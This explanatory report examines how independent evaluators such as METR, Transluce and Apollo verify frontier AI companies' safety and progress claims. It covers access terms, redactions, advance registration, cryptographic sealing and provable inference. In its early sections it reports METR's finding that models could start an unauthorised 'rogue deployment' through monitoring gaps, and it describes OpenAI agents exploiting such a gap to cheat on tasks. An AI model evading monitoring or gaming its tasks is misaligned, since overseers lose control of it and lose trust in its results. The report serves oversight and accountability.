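For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

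The study assessed companies rather than models, and METR intends to repeat it periodically instead of waiting for model launches. This improves on system cards, because a company can use a model internally long before publishing anything about it.

METR investigated whether a model could start a *rogue deployment*, running inside the company without permission and for its own purposes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one. Part of the evidence came from METR's David Rein, who worked inside Anthropic as a *red-teamer* (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses). He found several weaknesses that a model could exploit.

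This was a finding about what models could do, and "minimal" is a low bar. Opportunity is also easier to establish than motive, because a red-teamer can prove a gap in the monitoring exists by getting through it but has to infer a model's motives from its behavior.

Events in the same month seemed to bear out the part about opportunity. OpenAI's agents found a gap of this kind, though they used it to complete or cheat on their tasks, which is not quite the danger METR described. An evaluator can warn a company about a weakness but may not be able to make it act. OpenAI had taken part in the study and still let a run continue after the alert on 27 June.

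### One question, three assessments

METR has examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research three times in 2026, and the results show how much access matters.

In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the models. METR considered the survey very weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A review like this can show that a conclusion lacks support without establishing the correct one.

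METR could also use internal data for its review of the August risk report. It then spent 12 August to 29 October on a much deeper assessment, published on 5 November, and this time produced its own estimate.

METR got the 1.9× figure by comparing how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Faster growth in the computing power used for training can also speed up progress, but The Indian Express quotes METR as "confident" that this was not the cause. METR then used internal data and interviews to estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

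METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR had good reasons to give a wider range than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, it warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore exaggerate real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

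METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, which an outsider could not have included even with full access to every public Claude model. Mowshowitz pointed out on thezvi that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. But they raised the estimate of the overall speed-up only slightly above the one in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card, well within the margin of error, so METR mostly confirmed the speed-up Anthropic had recently published.

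The estimate does not settle whether AI alone had doubled Anthropic's pace. The Opus 5.5 card said no such doubling had been found. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, a doubling from AI alone would require a total rate of 2.25×, which is within both of METR's ranges.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's internal Slack, users of the most capable internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because an individual's speed-up can differ from the company's. For example, if AI makes a researcher 12 times faster at half of her work and no faster at the other half, she finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. METR was equally sceptical in May of a staff survey that pointed towards a more reassuring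 conclusion, so it doesn't seem to dismiss surveys only when it dislikes the answer.

According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's finding merely reflected its expectations.

METR's most worrying claim, and the one it is least sure of, is that it saw no evidence of any major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in this conclusion. Readers can't judge the claim because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles.

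### What the redactions took away

*Redaction* is the removal of information from an assessor's report before publication at the company's request. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, Anthropic could redact anything in the November report that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its own findings depended on the missing material, and publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

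METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that the table or the text accounts for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted allowed several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put the pieces together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. If the redacted evidence were a single clear measurement, they would only have to trust METR to have read it correctly. If a second team studied the same evidence and decided that AI accounted for 40% of the acceleration, it would put AI's contribution at about 1.4× rather than 1.7×, and outsiders could not tell which team was right. METR acknowledges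 that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question of this importance.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reprints, he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because if the danger is that AI development is accelerating, publishing instructions for accelerating it would add to that danger. But the same reasoning would justify withholding nearly any detailed evidence on the subject, whether it flattered the company or embarrassed it, so outsiders can't infer much from Anthropic's decision to withhold it.

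The headline finding was also not clearly against Anthropic's interests. KSL reported that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever. Investors might well welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's independence is therefore a better reason to believe the finding than Anthropic's willingness to let it appear.

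### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. Anthropic announced that arrangement on 15 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo; METR; Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models; and Goodfire, which specialises in *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings.

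| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate agreed topic for each organisation |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October; no end date reported | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
| Staff contact | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
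| Internal messages | No separate rule reported; tools roughly match those of Anthropic's risk teams | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, and METR may publicly dispute their use | Confidential information; for Apollo, not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish after redaction; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

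Anthropic's terms are clearly stronger than those of the November assessment on staff contact and publication. They also allow narrower grounds for redaction, but this may not change the outcome much, because Anthropic's examples of information too sensitive to publish include details of training and computing power. Those details are likely to matter in any study of how fast its models are improving.

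CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, which comes with similar publication rights and the access of an employee.

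A review's value as evidence depends partly on which tier the reviewer was in. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped develop the virology test, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. If its review is favourable, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one, which is the same problem they have with a selected demonstration. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

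Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally aims to share such details, after internal approval, when the issue is important enough. Excluding privileged material could be a bigger problem after an incident, because many of the most useful documents may be privileged if the company runs its internal inquiry through its lawyers.

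Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and Krell pointed out that those examiners work in much larger teams with decades of practice. He has no special knowledge of the arrangement, but the Hugging Face investigation supports him, since the three people who ran it had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents. The six at Anthropic have more time and could well find something serious. But if they report no problem in some part of the company, outsiders will need to know whether they had time to look there.

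### What OpenAI's assessors can look at

OpenAI's agreements give outsiders a close look at a few things. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's promise that METR can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from this run and set its own priorities within it. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can search it for failures that the company's own tests missed. With a fixed scope, readers can at least tell what the assessor set out to check.

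Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he seems to be right. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it will probably tell outsiders less than the other three assessments.

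Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms unusually clearly. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and read their unedited reasoning. They will also see selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

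The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. Some of the models behind the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach were unreleased, and if Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could not tell the public. It would have to report the finding to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will receive the complete report. That is better than leaving the matter to the staff who run the models, but outsiders would have to rely on the committee to act.

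Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. After the alert on 27 June, for example, on-call staff advised against stopping the run. If an employee told Apollo about advice like this, Apollo could probably confirm from the records that the run had continued, but the advice itself might exist only in internal messages, which Apollo apparently can't read. If OpenAI refused to confirm the advice, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the employee had said.

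The rule has a sensible purpose, because an informal remark may be wrong and a company should have a chance to correct it. But OpenAI could have corrected such remarks without having the power to keep them out of the report.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of this. Boise State Public Radio quotes Von Arx objecting that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may well deter employees with complaints about the company.

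OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

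The point about standards is partly right. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic, too, considers the rules on evaluators' access, reporting and funding unsettled. But OpenAI could have drawn on a proposal METR had published a month earlier, which called for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard for evaluators' working conditions, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its own conditions. And OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know roughly what its own employees can see.

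The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Anthropic had given METR access much closer to an employee's a month earlier, so it was evidently possible. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which required independent assessment of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly meet that weaker commitment. He also welcomes them because OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, and he hopes the pilots will lead to the access Altman described.

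Companies have made concessions on such terms before. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce has also promised to report which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined, and that record will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than its present assurances.

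The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had fired three safety employees in October. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedding works only if auditors get the same access as employees instead of being hired for a specific job.

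In the statement NPR quoted, OpenAI defended the programme but gave no reason for the dismissals. It may have fired the three for reasons unrelated to evaluators, and recently fired employees are not neutral witnesses. But Korbak knew from experience what outside investigators had needed from OpenAI, and the published terms bear out his complaint about access. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals could also affect the assessments. Employees who suspect that their colleagues were fired for supporting outside scrutiny will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor, especially if OpenAI has to know about the conversation beforehand.

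## Advance commitments and technical proofs

A company can make it harder for itself to report evidence selectively or alter it, even without an outside evaluator on site. The methods address different problems, so adopting only one leaves the others unsolved.

| Method | Failure it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | The company picks results after seeing them | The registered test may be too easy |
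| Letting observers choose demonstration tasks | Staging and hidden failures | Many important tasks are too long or too dangerous to show |
| Sealing results | The company alters records later | The records may be false or incomplete from the start |
| Holding out test questions | The model has practised on the test | Questions can leak once an evaluator uses them |
| Provable inference and secure hardware | A different model produced the answers | The test may be poor or the list of tests incomplete |
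| Reporting standards | Readers don't know how the evidence arose | The report may be untrue |

### Fixing the test before the result

In *advance registration*, a company publishes its plan before it knows any results. The plan lists the tests, the threshold for each, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The company later publishes every result. Medical researchers also register trials in advance.

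Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one of a company's safety tests. If the company runs five independent tests and reports only the passes, the chance that it has at least one to report is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). If it has to name a single test beforehand, that chance falls to 20%.

A company that sees the score first can also set the danger threshold just above it. Safety policies limit this somewhat because they define thresholds before a model exists, but the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. Before Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, for example, a registered plan could have stated how many teams of generalists would have to beat the specialists for the model to count as dangerous. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) observe in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that companies almost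 never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold when they summarise outside attempts to get weapons help from a model.

A company could get around registration by running the tests privately and then registering only the ones that went well. A plan is therefore more convincing if the company publishes it before the model finishes training, or if an outsider writes the questions afterwards. A registered test can still be a bad one, but critics could at least object to it before anyone knew which side the objection would help.

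A rigid plan for testing dangerous skills could do harm, because testers should keep trying new prompts and tools as they learn what works. It would be better to register a minimum amount of testing in advance and label anything testers add later. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good model because METR marked which of its three estimates followed its usual rule.

### Letting the observer choose

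For a live demonstration, the observer could bring a long list of tasks and draw some at random on the day, and the company would show every attempt. The random draw also protects the company, since a hostile observer can't pick only the tasks the model is known to fail.

If a model can do 60 of the 100 tasks on a list, a presenter who chooses the tasks can always show ten successes out of ten. If ten tasks are drawn at random, the chance that the model succeeds at all of them is below 1%. An observer who sees ten successes from a random draw can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is at least about 74% on tasks like those on the list.

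Neither of the edited videos could have been made the same way under such rules. A visitor typing her own questions to Gemini would have known whether they contained hints, and Tesla could not have mapped the route in advance if its passenger had chosen it on arrival. The rules are less useful for the claims that worry regulators most. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days on the UK institute's defended network, which is too long for a press event, and nobody should draw weapons tasks in front of an audience.

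### Sealing the results

A company that has good reason to keep its records private for a while can still commit itself to them by publishing a *cryptographic hash*, a kind of fingerprint, as Anthropic did for its withheld Mythos Preview files. A standard formula calculates the hash from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

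1. The company saves each result in its own file, with the question, the model's answer and the score.
2. It adds a long random number to each file. Without one, an outsider who knew the rest of the file could discover a secret score by trying every number from 0 to 100 until the hash matched.
3. It calculates the hashes and publishes them somewhere it can't edit later.
4. When a checker asks for a result, the company hands over that file, including the random number.
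5. The checker recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, the company hasn't changed the file since.

Suppose a company seals 200 results in this way, then alters 20 of the scores in the table it publishes. A checker picks 20 results at random and compares the sealed files with the table. The first pick has a 180 in 200 chance of being unaltered. If it is, the second has a 179 in 199 chance, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about an 11% chance that every pick is unaltered, so the checker has about an 89% chance of finding at least one altered score.

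Random checks are much worse at catching changes when only a few scores have been altered. If the company altered two, a random check of 20 files would find at least one of them 19% of the time, and the checker would have to open 155 files to have a 95% chance. So it makes sense to ask for the results that matter most to the company's conclusion as well as a random sample.

The checker also has to make the draw after the company publishes both the hashes and the table. Otherwise, the company could avoid altering the results it expects to hand over. The company must also get only one draw. If it could secretly start again, with an 11% chance of escaping detection each time, it would need about nine tries on average to succeed.

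A hash protects a record from undetected changes only once the company has published the hash. The company could already have falsified the record or left out an embarrassing result. Registering tests in advance helps reveal omissions, because if a company announces 200 tests in March and hashes 180 results in June, anyone can see that 20 are missing.

### FrontierMath and its hidden problems

Even an accurate record is misleading if the model was trained on the test. A *held-out test* prevents this by keeping the questions, or at least the answers, from the developer.

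FrontierMath shows why it matters who owns a test. Epoch AI created this set of difficult maths problems. Our World in Data puts the total at 350, of which only 12 are public. OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024, and the public learned only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.

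According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI got many of the benchmark's problems and solutions before it announced o3. Most of the mathematicians involved had reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that his organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

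OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI's side denied using the problems to guide o3's development at all, and it had probably had them for only a few months. Epoch AI's project lead believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set, which was unfinished.

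The holdout set makes it possible to check for memorisation, because a model that has memorised solutions should do much better on the 250 problems OpenAI could study than on the other 50. But if a model can be expected to solve about 25% of each set, chance alone could make the two scores differ by up to 13 points. Wholesale memorisation would probably show up, whereas a modest advantage from knowing what kinds of problem to practise might not.

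Held-out questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company's servers, which is why ARC Prize would not run its private questions on Fable 5. Readers also can't rely on companies to report contamination. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

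### Proving which model answered

A company may also earn a good score with a different model from the one it releases, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. *Provable inference* would let outsiders detect such a switch. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, it then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a file that lets others verify that the fingerprinted model generated the reply from the prompt, without revealing the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains that anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof, and that the check fails if the text came from another model.

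South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) had already proposed bundling such proofs to show that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score on a public test. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* notes that the technique could expose a company that secretly used a more expensive model to inflate its results. It would also have let evaluators identify which of Fable 5's answers came from Opus 4.8. Even without proofs, a published fingerprint for each checkpoint would have made the confusion over Mythos Preview much less likely.

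Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these costs.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 graphics processor | About 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second |
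| Processor time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, rising to 94 at the heaviest load |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |

At that speed, one H100 could prove the answers to 300 short questions in about 47 minutes. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, gives a slower time for FlashProve, 58.8 seconds for a single request, perhaps because the prover is more efficient when it handles several at once. Even at that rate, the 300 proofs would take about five hours. An evaluator could easily do this, but a company with millions of users could not practically prove every reply.

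These proofs have quickly become faster to produce. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best of them as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to an Anthropic figure reported by Infobae. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds. A company called Attestable claims a speed of 53 tokens per second on a different model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* noted that outsiders could not rerun the company's benchmarks as of August.

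FlashProve is still far from useful for most safety tests. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, far too few for an agent's work or a long chain of reasoning. According to UA.News, no lab, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy it.

It also proves the calculations of a simplified model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token. Commercial services use more flexible arithmetic and usually some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the simplified model's choices, and none matched at every position. A strict check would therefore reject an honest company's normal replies. A looser check accepts some mismatches, but passing it doesn't establish how the text was generated.

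One way around this is to check random parts of the calculation the service performed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds, though on models far smaller than today's leading ones. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. If a fraction σ of the work is bad and the checker samples k parts, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − σ)^k. If a tenth of the work is bad, 20 samples would catch it 88% of the time, almost the same as in the altered-scores example.

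Song wants far greater certainty than that, because a provider could keep retrying until a proof passed. By default, the scheme's guarantee covers only providers who get at least half of the work wrong, which takes 315 samples. Covering those who get a tenth wrong would take 2,073. The design comes from a single independent researcher whose complete proofs are for small models, so it is promising but not yet a tested alternative.

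### Audits in secure hardware

Some AI chips can already provide a different kind of assurance, called *remote attestation*. The chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that this can prove nobody has tampered with the code. In an audit, the company and the evaluator would agree on a model file and a test program, and the chip would sign a statement that it had run both and produced a certain score. With the right set-up, the evaluator wouldn't see the weights and the company wouldn't see the questions, which would remove ARC Prize's objection.

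This should need much less computing than FlashProve, because the chip runs the model more or less normally instead of constructing a proof. But outsiders have to trust the chip's maker. Song points out that the guarantee depends on the maker's keys and firmware and doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. According to noze, the protection declared for Nvidia's H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious exception if the audited company keeps the chip in its own building.

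Neither technique can show that a test was good. A company could prove that its released model gave every answer in a test so weak that dangerous models pass it too. It could also prove its results on ten tests and never mention five others. With FlashProve, the company can't repeat a question until it gets the answer it wants, because the simplified model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but it can reword the question. Outsiders also need to know which model the fingerprint stands for, and Ticong notes that they should get it from a trusted party other than the provider.

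### What a report should disclose

Most readers will never open a sealed file or check a proof, so they depend on the written report. STREAM and Evaluation Cards mainly cover how a test worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each report also disclose who the auditors were, what access and time they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work.

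One study scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers payment and the choice of auditors. None of the reports listed conditions that would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

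The scores measure how much a report discloses, not the quality of the work. A report that admitted it had no outside review and explained why would get full marks on that point. Some recent reports disclose more, such as METR's on Opus 5.5, which gave both the payment terms and the number of days. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to verify what a report discloses, and that filling in a card takes time that evaluators often lack.

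Vishwarupe and colleagues want missing evidence to have consequences, and propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require extra material with any paper claiming that an advanced model is safe enough. Researchers submitting such a paper would list their safety claims, say which version of the model they tested, and by default publish the prompts, code and scoring rules needed to check each claim.

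The strongest objection is that publishing a test of a model's weapons skills could help attackers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that researchers could show such material to a confidential panel of five to seven reviewers, who would publish a short statement on how well it supported the claim. Medical ethics boards and the teams that handle unpatched software flaws already work with secret material this way. In the proposal's invented example, the panel reports, without revealing any dangerous prompts, that an automated grader disagreed with human graders about 8% of the time and that nobody had tested the model as an agent.

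If the material is too sensitive even for the panel, the researchers could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that the model is below a danger threshold. This is the best idea in the proposal because it lets a company keep a real secret but not base a strong claim on it.

The panel would be small and slow, and the pilot would cover at most five papers per conference, with each paper taking 40 to 60 hours of reviewers' time. Finding independent reviewers could also be difficult, because few people have the expertise and many of them have worked with the companies. The main proposal limits the panel to academics and government institute staff, but an appendix would also admit evaluators such as METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

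A company can also avoid a conference's rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be true for research papers, but companies usually publish the safety claims that accompany a release in a system card. Conference review also takes months, while a company may release its next model within weeks. Companies could adopt the same rules for system cards, but no conference could reject a card that broke them.

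## Who appoints, pays and can compel evaluators

An evaluator with excellent access to a company can still depend on it. AI companies usually choose their own evaluators, agree the scope with them and decide whether to invite them back, and some also pay them. An evaluator who expects to need the company again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* appeared in September 2026, soon after the leading companies had promised to let evaluators in. It discusses how to make sure that this access produces useful results. Invented numbers can illustrate the distinction in its title. Suppose an independent evaluator would publish a favourable report on 95% of safe companies and 10% of unsafe ones. A favourable report then multiplies the odds that a company is safe by 9.5. If another evaluator sees the same records but depends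 on the companies it evaluates, and softens half of its bad findings about unsafe ones, it will publish favourable reports on 55% of unsafe companies. A favourable report from this evaluator multiplies the odds by only 1.7.

### Staying on the company's good side

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it said in one report that free use of the companies' products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship", according to NPR. METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. These disclosures are a reason to trust METR more than an evaluator that discloses nothing, but they don't remove its dependence on the companies.

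Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes the view that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", which leads to short deadlines and limited access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". SecureBio, for example, got four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had agreed to five. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

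In September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, keep full editorial control, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. The arrangement fails the first condition if Accenture's other work for Anthropic is significant.

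Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each of its four assessors and had the final say on much of what they will investigate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest, since its parent company is suing OpenAI, but its objection about control is still sound. A company that can narrow one assessor's scope and approve another's staff can keep an awkward question out of the report without influencing anyone's conclusions.

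Finding assessors without ties to the companies is hard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have already met the people they assess. A rule against past connections would exclude many of the most competent evaluators.

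### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions and reported to the regulator.

The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements alone should have cost, which suggested that some auditors were skipping them.

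In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different auditing system at 473 plants over two years, making four changes for a randomly chosen half of them.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 that the other plants reported paying, and was high enough to cover the work.
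3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

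Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so a few unusually dishonest firms can't explain the result.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes reinforced one another. For example, a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checking alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

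### What carries over to AI

Auditors in other fields also have an incentive to please whoever decides on their next job. Gujarat's pollution audits were already compulsory, and auditors faced rotation and penalties, so these measures are not enough by themselves. A law that requires AI companies to be audited but lets each company hire its own auditor could easily reproduce the system that failed in Gujarat.

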